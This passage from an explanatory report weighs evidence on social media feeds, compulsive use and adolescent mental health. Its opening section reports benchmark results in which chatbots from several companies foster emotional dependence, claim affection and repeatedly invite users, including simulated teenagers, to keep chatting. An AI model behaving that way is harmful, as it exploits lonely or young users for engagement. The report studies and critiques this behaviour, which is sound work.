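| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.14; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.26 | Claude Opus 5.5: 28.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-nano: 0.39; GPT-5: 0.40 | GPT-6 Astra: 19.2% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.80; Gemini 3 Flash: 0.82 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: about 34% |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast: 0.82; older Grok fast model: 0.99 | Grok 4.7: 13.8% |

Grok comes last on one test and first on the other, most likely because the tests used different Grok models. Huang and colleagues also tested Grok 3, which broke the rules in 67.3% of checks, the worst result of all 26 models. Grok 4.7 came out 19 months later, so test results for a company's chatbot can go out of date quickly. The open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which anyone can download and build into an app, have improved more slowly and still break the rules in around 60% of checks.

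These percentages don't describe ordinary conversations, because Huang and colleagues chose messages that had already led older models to break the rules. The averages from Singh and colleagues include control conversations in which the user showed no growing attachment, so they understate what happened when the user did. The gap between models also depended on the judge. The worst model scored seven times as high as the best when Anthropic's Claude was the judge and 2.4 times as high when GPT-5.2 was, though the ranking hardly changed.

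Neither test included teenagers. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) simulated them in six-turn conversations with ten models. The models were scored on whether they avoided behaviour that builds emotional dependence. They passed 35% of the time on average, and the best, Claude Sonnet 5, passed 59.7% of the time. When scored on whether they avoided inviting the user to continue or come back, the models passed only 1.7% of the time.

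A failure rate that high may mean that the test counts any friendly offer of further help. Still, one person interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) complained that "every chat ends with a series of questions" and compared this to social media. A closing question can help a student who is stuck, so it would be more informative to know whether companies keep such questions because they help or because they lengthen chats.

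Models also did slightly worse with simulated teenagers on the part of the dependence test that measures good behaviour, such as giving emotional support without claiming affection or constant availability. They passed 58.9% of the time with teenagers and 66.7% with adults, a difference of about seven conversations in 90. There was no clear difference in how well they avoided harmful behaviour. The researchers tested the underlying models, so they could have missed protections that a company adds to its app for teenagers.

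### Do companies profit from longer chats?

OpenAI says it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent, and its flat subscription fees give that claim some support. But most ChatGPT users don't pay for its main plans. In October 2025 it had 800 million weekly users, and a reported 35 million of them (about 4%) subscribed to Plus or Pro, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*.

Advertising has since changed the incentive. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a trial in February for American adults on the free and low-cost Go plans. By August the company had also launched ads in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. It selects ads based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's reactions to earlier ads. More expensive plans have no ads, and free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day.

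OpenAI says that it optimises ChatGPT's answers for helpfulness and that advertisements do not influence them. Even if advertisers don't influence the answers, each extra conversation is now another chance to show an advertisement, as on a feed. OpenAI also looked at usage patterns when it tested the GPT-4o update, and outsiders can't see how much weight it gives them today. The subscription defence is even weaker for companion apps, three of which already carried advertising when De Freitas and colleagues tested them.

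The financial motive to keep users engaged is less direct for teenagers. OpenAI shows no advertisements to users who say they are under 18 or who its software predicts are under 18. If it correctly identifies a 15-year-old on the free plan, each extra hour of use costs the company money and earns it no advertising revenue, at least until the user turns 18.

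## Are young people addicted to social media?

It is hard to establish whether feeds make young people use social media compulsively, partly because doctors have no agreed definition of social media addiction. In large school surveys, roughly 4% to 11% of adolescents report enough symptoms for researchers to call their use problematic, though the share is much higher in some countries. The best evidence that people use social media more than they mean to comes from an experiment on adults.

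### The diagnostic position

Psychiatrists rely on two manuals: the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, now in its eleventh edition (ICD-11), and the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders, currently DSM-5-TR. Both include gambling disorder, an addiction that involves no drug. ICD-11 also includes gaming disorder, which it defines by poor control over gaming, giving gaming increasing priority over other activities, and continuing to game despite harm. DSM-5-TR lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs further study.

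Neither manual lists social media addiction. *Social Media Use in Youth* (Velez, Rached and colleagues, 2026), a guide for psychiatrists that the American Psychiatric Association approved in June, confirms this and uses the term "problematic social media use" instead. The association's proposed change to its manual, which it opened for public comment in spring 2026, concerned autism.

The omission is weak evidence that no such disorder exists. Boer, Stevens and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of the Social Media Disorder Scale in Adolescents*, point out that work on the DSM-5 was already under way when smartphones spread around 2012, and that manuals usually take decades to recognise a new disorder. Marc Potenza, a psychiatrist at Yale, told the magazine Psychiatric Times that doctors could potentially use ICD-11's category for "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviors" (Kuntz,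 2026, *Engineered Addiction*). In the same article, Petros Levounis, a former president of the American Psychiatric Association, said he thinks some people may be addicted to social media much as others are to alcohol, but that they may be a small group.

Potenza and his colleagues define problematic social media use by the trouble it causes rather than by its frequency, Psychiatric News reported. By that definition, the 36% of American teenagers who told Pew that they use at least one platform almost constantly don't necessarily have a problem.

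### How researchers count problematic users

Because there is no established diagnosis of social media addiction, researchers adapt the criteria for gambling and gaming disorders. The Social Media Disorder Scale consists of nine yes-or-no questions for adolescents about the past year. *Validation of the Social Media Disorder Scale using network analysis* analyses the answers of 13,377 Czech adolescents.

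| Symptom | Experience in the past year | Answered yes |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | Could think only of the next chance to use social media | 16.1% |
| Tolerance | Felt dissatisfied because they wanted more time on it | 13.9% |
| Withdrawal | Often felt bad when they could not use it | 17.9% |
| Persistence | Tried to cut down and failed | 25.7% |
| Displacement | Neglected hobbies, sport or other activities for it | 13.1% |
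| Problems | Regularly argued with others about their use | 14.9% |
| Deception | Regularly lied to parents or friends about time spent | 10.2% |
| Escape | Often used it to get away from negative feelings | 26.4% |
| Conflict | Had a serious conflict with family over it | 12.2% |
| **Six or more symptoms** | | **5.1%** |

The usual cut-off is six symptoms. Boer and colleagues tested the scale on 6,626 Dutch pupils aged 12 to 16 and sorted them statistically into groups with similar answers. In the largest group, 62% of pupils, most reported no more than one symptom. Another 35% typically reported two to five, and most of the remaining 4% reported at least six. The groups differed in how many symptoms they had, and no particular symptom distinguished the worst affected. The cut-off therefore divides a continuous range, and it is based on patterns in the answers rather than clinical interviews.

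Changing such a rule can greatly change the result. In *Heterogeneity of Prevalence of Social Media Addiction Across Multiple Classification Schemes*, Cheng, Ebrahimi and Luk (2022) gave British and American adults the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, which asks people to rate six symptoms from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often). The researchers then applied four commonly used rules to the same answers.

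| Who counts as addicted | UK (573 adults) | US (474 adults) |
|---|---|---|
| Rates all six symptoms 4 or higher | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Rates at least four symptoms 4 or higher | 4% | 2.5% |
| Rates all six symptoms 3 or higher | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Rates at least four symptoms 3 or higher | 15% | 11% |

The British estimate rises about twentyfold without any change in people's behaviour. Cheng and colleagues prefer the loosest rule because it came closest to the high-risk group that a statistical method found in the data. The rule is therefore a reasonable way to find people who may need help, but it can't show that 15% of British adults have a disorder.

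Researchers who study adolescents disagree about the cut-off too. Velez and colleagues describe a Bergen score of 24 out of 30 as the threshold for probable addiction, while a study of Saudi adolescents, *Problematic social media use, digital health literacy, and psychological distress*, used 18. A teenager who chose the middle answer to every question would score 18. Prevalence estimates also vary between samples. *Problematic Social Media Use* classed 4.5% of a national sample of Hungarian adolescents as at risk, and cites earlier estimates ranging from 1.6% of Nigerian undergraduates to 47% of Malaysian college students.

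### Problematic use across Europe

Repeating the same survey questions can still reveal a change. The WHO-supported Health Behaviour in School-aged Children study (HBSC) uses the nine-question scale. According to the WHO's *Teens, screens and mental health* (2024), its 2022 round covered almost 280,000 pupils aged 11, 13 and 15 in 44 countries and regions across Europe, central Asia and Canada. The share with problematic use rose from 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2022.

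HBSC reports that problematic social media use was more common among girls (13%) than boys (9%), and most common at age 13. In Scotland, the rate among 13-year-old girls rose from 11% to 22%, according to the University of Glasgow's *International study reveals insights into young people's online habits in Scotland*. Euronews (2024) reported that national rates ranged from 5% in the Netherlands to 22% in Romania.

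The overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance because the sample is so large, but its cause is uncertain. The two rounds took place before and after the pandemic lockdowns, which Velez and colleagues say increased isolation and dependence on digital devices. TikTok also grew quickly in those years, and teenagers may have become more willing to report symptoms as adults talked more about addiction. HBSC runs every four years, so the 2025–26 round should help show whether the rise outlasted the pandemic.

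Dutch and Romanian teenagers use many of the same apps, so app design alone probably doesn't explain the fourfold difference between them. Much of it probably comes from family rules, what else there is to do, or how willing pupils are to admit to a problem. The questionnaire also covers more than feeds. The Dutch version defined social media to include WhatsApp and other messaging services, so a pupil who couldn't stop messaging a friend could have counted as a problematic user.

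### Addictive use and suicidal behaviour

In 2025, Xiao and colleagues published a study in the medical journal JAMA that grouped US children and adolescents by how their addictive use of screens developed over time. Kuntz reports that those whose addictive use of social media or mobile phones was high or increasing had two to three times the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

Kuntz misleadingly describes this as a finding about "extended screen use", but a child can spend hours on a phone without losing control. The risks are also relative. If 3% of children with low addictive use reported suicidal behaviour, two to three times the risk would mean 6% to 9% of the higher-risk group did. That would be a serious difference, although more than 90% of the higher-risk group would not report suicidal behaviour.

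Xiao and colleagues could distinguish increasingly compulsive use from stable use, but another change in a child's life, such as bullying, could have caused both the compulsive use and the suicidal thoughts. The study is good reason for a doctor to ask a child who can't put the phone down about suicidal thoughts, but it is much weaker evidence that the phone caused those thoughts.

### Measuring self-control directly

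Questionnaires depend on how people judge themselves, whereas the experiment in *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) measured behaviour. The paper uses an economic definition of addiction, which combines habit formation (use today increases later use) with a self-control problem (people use more than they planned).

In 2020 economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements. An app recorded how long each participant spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test for habit formation, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the group still spent 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that their habit had weakened somewhat.

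To test self-control, the researchers let a random group set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, so people set it before they were tempted. Although nobody paid them to use the tool, 89% did, and the group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which suggests that they doubted their own self-control.

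The economists then used these results in a mathematical model of how people decide to use the apps. They estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. Participants also consistently underestimated their future use, whereas Kleinberg's model of feeds assumes that users predict it correctly.

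The 22-minute drop was measured directly, while the 31% depends on the model's assumptions. The researchers guided participants through setting their limits, which probably made the tool more effective than one people have to find in their phone's settings. Some of the recorded time was web browsing, and the experiment took place before short-video feeds had spread to most platforms. The participants were volunteers, but the estimated effect of self-control problems grew when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the US population.

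The most important limitation here is that the participants' average age was 34 and none was under 18. Results were similar among those under 30, whose average age was 24. Allcott and colleagues suggest that adolescents may form habits more easily and be less aware of their lack of control, in which case the adult figure would be too low for them. But they also say that adolescents may not have settled views about how much social media is good for them. The experiment measures the gap between how much people use social media and how much they would choose in advance to use it, which is hard to define for someone without such views.

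### Do people exaggerate their own addiction?

Some users who call themselves addicted may just have a strong habit. Anderson and Wood (2025) asked 380 American adults about their Instagram use and found that 18% believed they were addicted but only 2% met the criteria, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025).

Anderson and Wood then ran an experiment with 824 people. One group reflected on their addiction to Instagram before answering questions about control and guilt, while the other answered the same questions straight away. Those who had reflected felt less in control and guiltier. If this also happens in daily life, campaigns that tell teenagers they are addicted could make them less confident that they can cut down. Turning off notifications or keeping the phone out of sight may also help change habits, and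 both are simpler than treatment for addiction.

The 2% figure is open to the same doubts as any other prevalence estimate. Among Cheng's American adults, who were about the same age on average, between 0.2% and 11% counted as addicted, depending on the rule. Even 11% is below 18%, so some exaggeration seems likely, but how much is uncertain. People who don't meet the criteria may still have trouble controlling their use. Most participants in the economists' experiment used social media at least somewhat more than they would have without self-control problems, and someone in that position might well call it addiction for want of a better word.

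The experiment also recorded how people felt, which may not match what they did afterwards. Reflection might have made some of them more realistic about how little control they had. Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that the study's main limitation was the participants' average age of 44, and called for it to be repeated with people aged 12 to 30. She added that people addicted to drugs may take a long time to recognise their addiction, or may never recognise it. Teenagers could therefore underestimate how addicted they are to social media, even though middle-aged adults overestimate it.

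Esther Rincón, a psychologist at CEU San Pablo University, agreed that people should not confuse a habit with an addiction, but said that clinicians see very serious cases, including children who are failing at school. Patients rarely arrive saying they are addicted to Instagram. They usually seek help for something else, such as anxiety, depression or a drug problem, and the compulsive use emerges later.

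### Is compulsive use a symptom of distress?

Rincón's patients could have become anxious because of their phones, or turned to their phones because they were anxious. Cheng and colleagues describe a theory of "compensatory" use, in which people go online to escape unpleasant feelings or to meet needs that real life doesn't. Velez and colleagues give the example of Sam, a 15-year-old who spends six to eight hours a day in online communities of anime fans. He feels understood there but judged by his classmates, and taking away his phone would not make him less afraid of them. His sleep and schoolwork have suffered, and he becomes more anxious when his parents try to limit his screen time.

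The survey data fit both this account and the opposite one. In the Dutch study by Boer and colleagues, 40% of problematic users had emotional problems, compared with 11% of pupils who reported no more than one symptom. For conduct problems, such as fighting or lying, the figures were 41% and 8%.

The questions themselves probably create part of these links. Unhappy pupils have more negative feelings to escape, so they are more likely to report using social media to escape them. The measure of conduct problems includes being accused of lying, and the social media scale includes a question about lying to parents. Short sleep doesn't overlap with any of the scale's nine questions, and it had the weakest link of those the researchers tested. The odds of sleeping less than recommended were 2.5 times as high among problematic users, while the odds of conduct problems were 8.4 times as high. This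 difference suggests that the largest ratios overstate what compulsive use adds, although overlapping questions don't explain the link with sleep.

Compulsive use can also begin as a symptom and become a problem of its own. Cheng and colleagues note that short-term relief may strengthen a person's dependence on social media, and Velez and colleagues think Sam's anxiety and his use probably reinforce each other. If so, a psychiatrist would have reason to treat both. Whether compulsive use is a symptom or a separate problem matters less to a regulator than it might seem, since a feature that exploits a lonely child's weak self-control could be harmful even if it didn't make the child lonely.

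### What survives without the word "addiction"

Whether or not the behaviour is called addiction, the economists' experiment found that adults spent more time on apps than they had planned, and a quarter of Czech adolescents said they had tried to cut down and failed. The European rise from 7% to 11% is a rise in the share of pupils who report at least six symptoms, which is worrying even without a diagnosis. The link with suicidal behaviour also remains, though its cause is unresolved.

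Researchers would need clinical interviews to support claims that a given percentage of teenagers have an illness, or that feeds act on them as nicotine does. The interviews would have to show that the teenagers who score highest are seriously impaired, and that depression or another condition doesn't better explain the impairment. None of these studies compared a personalised feed with a plain one, so they don't show that the way companies tune their feeds causes compulsive use.

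## Does social media harm young people's mental health?

Teenagers who use social media heavily are more likely to be depressed than those who use it lightly. Researchers disagree about how much of that link is causal. Adults who stop using Facebook or Instagram for several weeks feel slightly better on average, but nobody has yet completed a large trial with healthy teenagers. The case that social media harms teenagers therefore rests mostly on surveys, studies that follow children for years, and comparisons between places that got Facebook or fast internet at different times.

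### How strong is the link?

In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in the US and the UK. Digital technology use explained 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing, about as much as eating potatoes did, according to Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media*. This percentage makes the link look smaller than it is because it is the square of the correlation. The correlation is about 0.06, so a teenager whose use was one standard deviation above average would typically score 0.06 standard deviations lower on wellbeing, which is still a small difference.

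The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose bestseller *The Anxious Generation* blames smartphones and social media for a rise in mental illness, thinks such averages hide the problem. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) object that the 2019 analysis combined girls with boys, social media with other technology, and depression with many other outcomes. A reanalysis limited to girls, social media, and anxiety and depression found much larger links. Haidt and Rausch make the same objection to a 2022 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) by Jeff Hancock and colleagues. Across 226 studies, social media use had almost no correlation with overall wellbeing (0.01), but it did correlate with depression (0.13) and anxiety (0.18). The separate figures are more informative because an anxious teenager can still have a good social life. But a correlation of 0.18 leaves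 about 97% of the variation in anxiety unexplained.

Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than an hour. Among girls, about a quarter of whom were in the five-hour group, the ratio was 2.65. The overall correlation between social media use and depression can still be small, because it also includes the many moderate users, who differ little from one another.

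A girl who spends five hours a day on social media probably differs in other ways from one who spends 30 minutes. Researchers adjust for the differences they have measured, but *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that this is enough. Allcott and colleagues applied the usual correlational methods to participants in an experiment, and the correlational and experimental results disagreed in unpredictable directions. Correlations could therefore understate the harm as easily as exaggerate it.

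### Does heavy use come before depression?

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, is one of Haidt's best-known critics. In *The great rewiring*, her review of his book, Odgers (2024) argued that when studies find links over time, they suggest that young people with existing problems use social media more or differently, which would make heavy use a symptom of distress.

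Nagata, Otmar and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, tested whether social media use predicted later depressive symptoms and whether symptoms predicted later use. They analysed three years of data on 11,876 American children who were 9 or 10 at the start. Over that time, average social media use rose from 7 minutes a day to 73. The children reported their own use and a parent or carer reported their symptoms, so a child's low mood could not create a link by affecting both sets of answers.

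The statistical model compared each child's social media use and depressive symptoms with their own usual levels. When a child's use was 1 SD above usual at the first follow-up, their symptoms a year later were 0.07 SD higher than usual. From the second follow-up to the third, the figure was 0.09 SD. There was no clear effect in the first year, when most of the children hardly used social media. Depressive symptoms did not predict later use in any year.

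Distress alone is therefore unlikely to explain the link at that age. The effect is small, though, since a rise of 0.09 SD is less than a quarter of a point on a symptom score that averaged 1.7 by the end of the study. A change in a child's life could also have increased both use and symptoms.

Several other studies had different results. Puukko, Hietajärvi and colleagues (2020), in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms*, followed 2,891 Finnish adolescents aged 13 to 19. Depressive symptoms predicted slightly more active social media use later, but active use did not predict later symptoms, which is the pattern Odgers describes. Nagata and colleagues cite an Australian study that found no link in either direction, and a Dutch one in which problematic use predicted worse mental health but the intensity of use did not. Platformer reports that a large study in Manchester found no detectable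 effect.

A newer Australian study, *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (2026), followed 1,195 young people in Melbourne. High depressive symptoms a year later were about 6 percentage points more common among those who used social media for more than two hours a day than among those who used it for less than an hour. The estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13. Because the study compared different adolescents, family circumstances could distort its results more easily than they could distort the results of Nagata and colleagues.

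Age may explain some of the disagreement. The American children were younger than the Finnish teenagers, and if early adolescence is the riskiest time, both results could be correct. Neither Haidt nor Odgers has changed position much. Haidt and Rausch accept that distress sometimes leads to more social media use, but say that the three studies Odgers cited do not rule out the reverse. In an April 2026 talk described in Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*, Odgers drew on her own studies of thousands of 10- to 14-year-olds. She said that depressed girls use social media more, but that use does not seem to predict later depression.

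### When Facebook and broadband arrived

The economists Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used Facebook's staged opening to US colleges between 2004 and 2006 as a natural experiment. Haidt and Rausch report that the study found symptoms of mental illness increased soon after Facebook arrived on a campus. This result includes any effects on students who never joined. But the students were mostly adults, and, as Allcott and colleagues point out, Facebook did not yet have a news feed.

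Other economists have compared places that got fast broadband at different times. According to Haidt and Rausch, studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the US all found that mental health worsened, most of all among young people and especially girls and women. Haidt writes in After Babel's *Yes, Social Media Really Is a Cause of the Epidemic* that the effect on hospital diagnoses in Spain appeared only among adolescent girls. But one study of American broadband between 2000 and 2008 found that mental health improved and suicides fell, which the researchers attribute mainly to a stronger local economy.

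These studies are persuasive about timing but don't isolate the cause, because broadband also brought games, streaming and pornography into teenagers' bedrooms. Researchers have to assume that social media caused most of the harm.

### What happens when people quit?

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Allcott and colleagues ran the largest trials of quitting social media, with American adults as participants. They paid a random 27% of participants $150 to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. They paid the rest $25 to deactivate for the first week only. Both groups therefore had some experience of quitting, which reduced the risk that one would report feeling better merely because it expected to. At the end, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks.

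Haidt and Rausch discuss two meta-analyses, one by Burnell and colleagues (2025) and one by the psychologist Chris Ferguson (2025). Both cover other experiments, most of them much smaller. The table compares the results.

| Evidence | Participants | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues: Facebook | 19,857 adults | 0.060 SD |
| Allcott and colleagues: Instagram | 15,585 adults | 0.041 SD |
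| The same Instagram trial: women aged 18 to 24 | Subgroup | 0.111 SD |
| Burnell and colleagues: 32 trials | 5,544 people | Depression 0.19 SD; anxiety 0.28 SD; wellbeing 0.22 SD |
| Ferguson: 27 studies | Not given | 0.088 SD, not clearly different from zero |

The Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of mood to about the 52nd. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. The effect on young women was larger, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it is more likely to be due to chance than if they had.

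Haidt and Rausch argue that Ferguson's average conceals a benefit, because he combined very short breaks with longer ones. In a reanalysis, breaks of less than a week worsened mental health by 0.175 SD, possibly because of something like withdrawal, while longer ones improved it by 0.156 SD. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the effect Burnell found on wellbeing is about four times as large as the effect of quitting Facebook for weeks.

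Small trials with disappointing results may go unpublished. The trials also differed in what they tested, as many of the smaller ones limited social media in general, whereas Allcott's participants gave up one app and could use the others. Tracking data from their phones showed that other apps took up about three-quarters of the time freed by leaving Facebook and all of the time freed by leaving Instagram.

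The choice between these estimates greatly changes the projected benefit. Haidt and Rausch apply Burnell's 0.22 SD to a wellbeing scale on which about 8% of people score low enough to suggest clinical depression. They calculate that two weeks of reduced use by young adults could cut that share by roughly a third. With the Facebook result of 0.06 SD, the cut would be about a ninth. Both figures depend on the assumption that everyone improves by the same amount, including the people with the lowest scores.

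Trials reported in 2026 have not settled the question. In four experiments, researchers asked more than 870 young adults to limit social media to 30 or 60 minutes a day, and their mental health did not improve. But Dolan (2026) reports in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* that most of those asked to cut down exceeded their limits. The results are therefore better evidence about the effect of asking people to cut down than about the effect of actually doing so.

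People who are already struggling may benefit more from cutting down. In a 2025 trial described by Haidt and Rausch, 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25 either cut their use to an hour a day for three weeks or carried on as usual. Those who cut down became less depressed and anxious and slept better. *Less social media usage is associated with improved internalizing symptoms* (Xiao, 2026) reports a similar pattern among young adults who used social media heavily and already had symptoms. But Allcott and colleagues found no clear difference in effect between people who started their trials in better and worse moods.

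### Trials with teenagers

Orben, now at the University of Cambridge, says in the university's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study* that she knows of no high-quality study that has substantially cut social media use among healthy under-18s and tracked the results. The article announced a trial in Bradford that she co-leads. The trial has a target of 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, according to Born in Bradford's *The IRL trial*.

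The researchers will randomly choose half of the school year groups to use an app that imposes a daily limit and a night-time curfew, so friends in the same year will cut down together, unlike in a trial that picks individuals. The team will measure anxiety, sleep, body image, bullying and time spent with friends, according to *UK teens to have social media curfew in world-first mental health study*, from St John's College, Cambridge. The study has no results yet, and the ISRCTN trial registry lists it as running from September 2026 to May 2027.

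Early evidence comes from a UK pilot that restricted teenagers' social media use with an overnight curfew, a 15-minute daily limit or a complete ban. All three groups reported better sleep and concentration, according to ICT Business' *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions*. Those under the ban reported the largest gains in focus but also the most disruption to their friendships. The findings are based on participants' own impressions.

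### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran its own deactivation study, code-named Mercury. Meta's scientists and the survey company Nielsen asked a random group of users to leave Facebook for a week. Those who did "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison", according to an internal document quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The study came to light in November 2025 through court filings by US school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms.

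The filing alleges that Meta then stopped the work instead of publishing it, and internally blamed the "existing media narrative" about the company for tainting the results. One employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. According to Haidt and Rausch, another warned that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's behaviour.

Meta says it ended the study because the methods were flawed and that it has long worked to protect teenagers, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*. Meta's worry about media coverage has some basis, since people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it. But the same worry applies to most trials of quitting, and the company could have tried a better design. That same year, it partnered with Allcott and colleagues on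 better-designed trials, under terms that prevented it from blocking publication.

The quoted finding concerns people who stopped using Facebook, not teenagers in particular, despite HackerNoon's headline. Project Mercury adds little to the published estimates of harm and matters mainly as evidence of what Meta knew.

### The dispute between Haidt and Odgers

Haidt and Rausch treat whether social media is safe for adolescents today as a separate question from whether it caused the rise in teenage depression, anxiety and self-harm that began in the early 2010s. Social media could be unsafe without having caused that rise. Much of their disagreement with Odgers is about the second question.

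Haidt's case starts with timing. He says that rates of anxiety and depression were generally flat in the 2000s and then rose sharply from about 2012, as teenagers moved their social lives onto smartphones. Odgers suggests other causes, including the lasting effects of the 2008 financial crisis on the poorest families, the opioid epidemic, school shootings and discrimination. Haidt replies that a crisis in 2008 is an odd explanation for a change four years later. He also cites an analysis by the psychologist Jean Twenge, which found that after 2012 depression rose faster among better-off American teenagers than among poor ones, the reverse of what one would expect if poverty were the main cause.

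Odgers has since put more emphasis on the adults around children. In her 2026 talk she said that parents' deaths from overdoses in the US more than doubled between 2011 and 2021, and that carers' mental health is among the strongest predictors of how children fare. The rise in overdose deaths fits the timing of the increase in distress among young Americans better than the financial crisis does. But it doesn't explain why distress also rose in the Nordic countries, Canada and Australia, which is Haidt's main argument against American causes.

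International comparisons create problems for Haidt's argument too. Odgers cites a study of 72 countries that found no consistent link between wellbeing and the spread of social media, although Haidt says its data are unreliable. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) note in the *Executive summary* of the World Happiness Report that young people have become much less happy in North America and Western Europe. Elsewhere, their happiness has not fallen relative to adults', even though social media is just as common. Haidt and Rausch point instead to tests of 15-year-olds, whose life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. The two findings cover different ages and periods, so both may be right. But if social media is a major cause of the declines, its effect must depend heavily on local conditions.

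Haidt argues that experiments on individuals miss the main harm, which occurs when a whole group of friends moves online. A girl who quits alone still has friends who would rather message than meet. In a 2023 study led by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn, US college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When asked to suppose that most others on campus would also quit, students were on average willing to pay for everyone to leave.

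Bursztyn's study shows that many students feel trapped, but it didn't measure their mental health. Odgers said in her talk that no study has tested whether removing social media improves teenagers' mental health. Haidt's theory would explain why trials on individuals find little effect, but they would also find little if the effect were small. The study of Facebook's arrival on campuses supports Haidt's theory, since it measured effects on whole groups. The Bradford trial should provide a more direct test with pupils of the right age.

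Official reviews have not resolved the dispute. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) examined three prominent reports on social media and adolescents. The reports cited similar types of research but shared less than 1% of their sources, so experts who appear to disagree about the evidence may have read different studies.

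### Sleep, body image and harmful content

Social media can harm young people in several ways, and an average effect on mood may miss some of them. Loss of sleep is perhaps the simplest, because a video can keep a child awake without being upsetting. Haidt and Rausch cite a 2025 Pew report in which 45% of US teenagers said social media reduced how much they slept. In the trial with distressed young people, sleep improved after they cut down, and in the UK pilot the overnight curfew improved sleep most consistently.

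Body image is a more specific concern. In an internal Meta survey of 50,590 Instagram users in ten countries, 37% of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26% of all users. Another internal study found that one in three teenage girls thought Instagram made their body image problems worse, while 22% thought it improved them. How young people react to what they see may matter more than how long they spend online. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* (2026) found that early adolescents' emotional reactions to people who seemed better off predicted a rise in depressive symptoms, but social media use did not.

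Harmful content and contact can do damage in minutes. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee and whistleblower, led an internal survey of more than 200,000 Instagram users. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13% had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week, and the same share had seen violent or disturbing images. Platformer criticised Odgers's talk for largely ignoring such direct harms. The criticism seems fair, because the lack of a link between hours of use and depression in a study is little evidence about harms such as strangers blackmailing boys over photos.

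### Who is most affected, and who benefits?

Girls seem to be at greater risk than boys in most of this research, including the British survey and the broadband studies. Age probably matters too. Haidt and Rausch describe a study in which the link between use and poor mental health was strongest at ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys, which roughly agrees with the Melbourne results. Gilbert (2026), in *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health*, reports a further Australian study which suggests that starting later may protect mental health, but that parents and schools may matter as much as access.

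Allcott and colleagues found that people over 35 gained more from leaving Facebook than younger users did. Heavier users did not clearly gain more than lighter ones on either platform, which is surprising if time spent causes the harm.

Many teenagers also report benefits. In Pew's survey, 74% said that social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, 63% said it gave them a creative outlet and 52% said it made them feel accepted or supported. Haidt and Rausch consider this irrelevant to whether the product is safe, and say that teenagers would probably report benefits from alcohol too. But the benefits matter to anyone deciding whether a particular child should stop using social media, especially if the child is isolated and their only close friends are online.

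Other parts of a teenager's life may matter more than social media. According to the World Happiness Report (2026), among girls in the UK and Ireland, the gain in life satisfaction associated with moving from a low to a high sense of belonging at school is four times as large as the gain associated with moving from high to low social media use. This is also a correlation, and happier girls may find it easier to feel that they belong.

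### How much of the harm comes from the feed?

Almost none of this research isolates the effect of the recommender system. Surveys that ask about hours per day count scrolling, posting and messaging friends together. The sexual advances in Béjar's survey came from other people, and a chronological feed would not necessarily have stopped them. Facebook seems to have harmed students in 2004, before it had a news feed, so personalised ranking can't explain all of the harm.

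The trials by Allcott and colleagues come a little closer to isolating the effect of feeds. Participants could keep using Messenger and WhatsApp, so they lost their feeds but not all contact with friends. But they spent much of the freed time on other apps, including TikTok and YouTube, which have their own recommender systems. The small improvements may therefore reflect switching feeds more than going without them.

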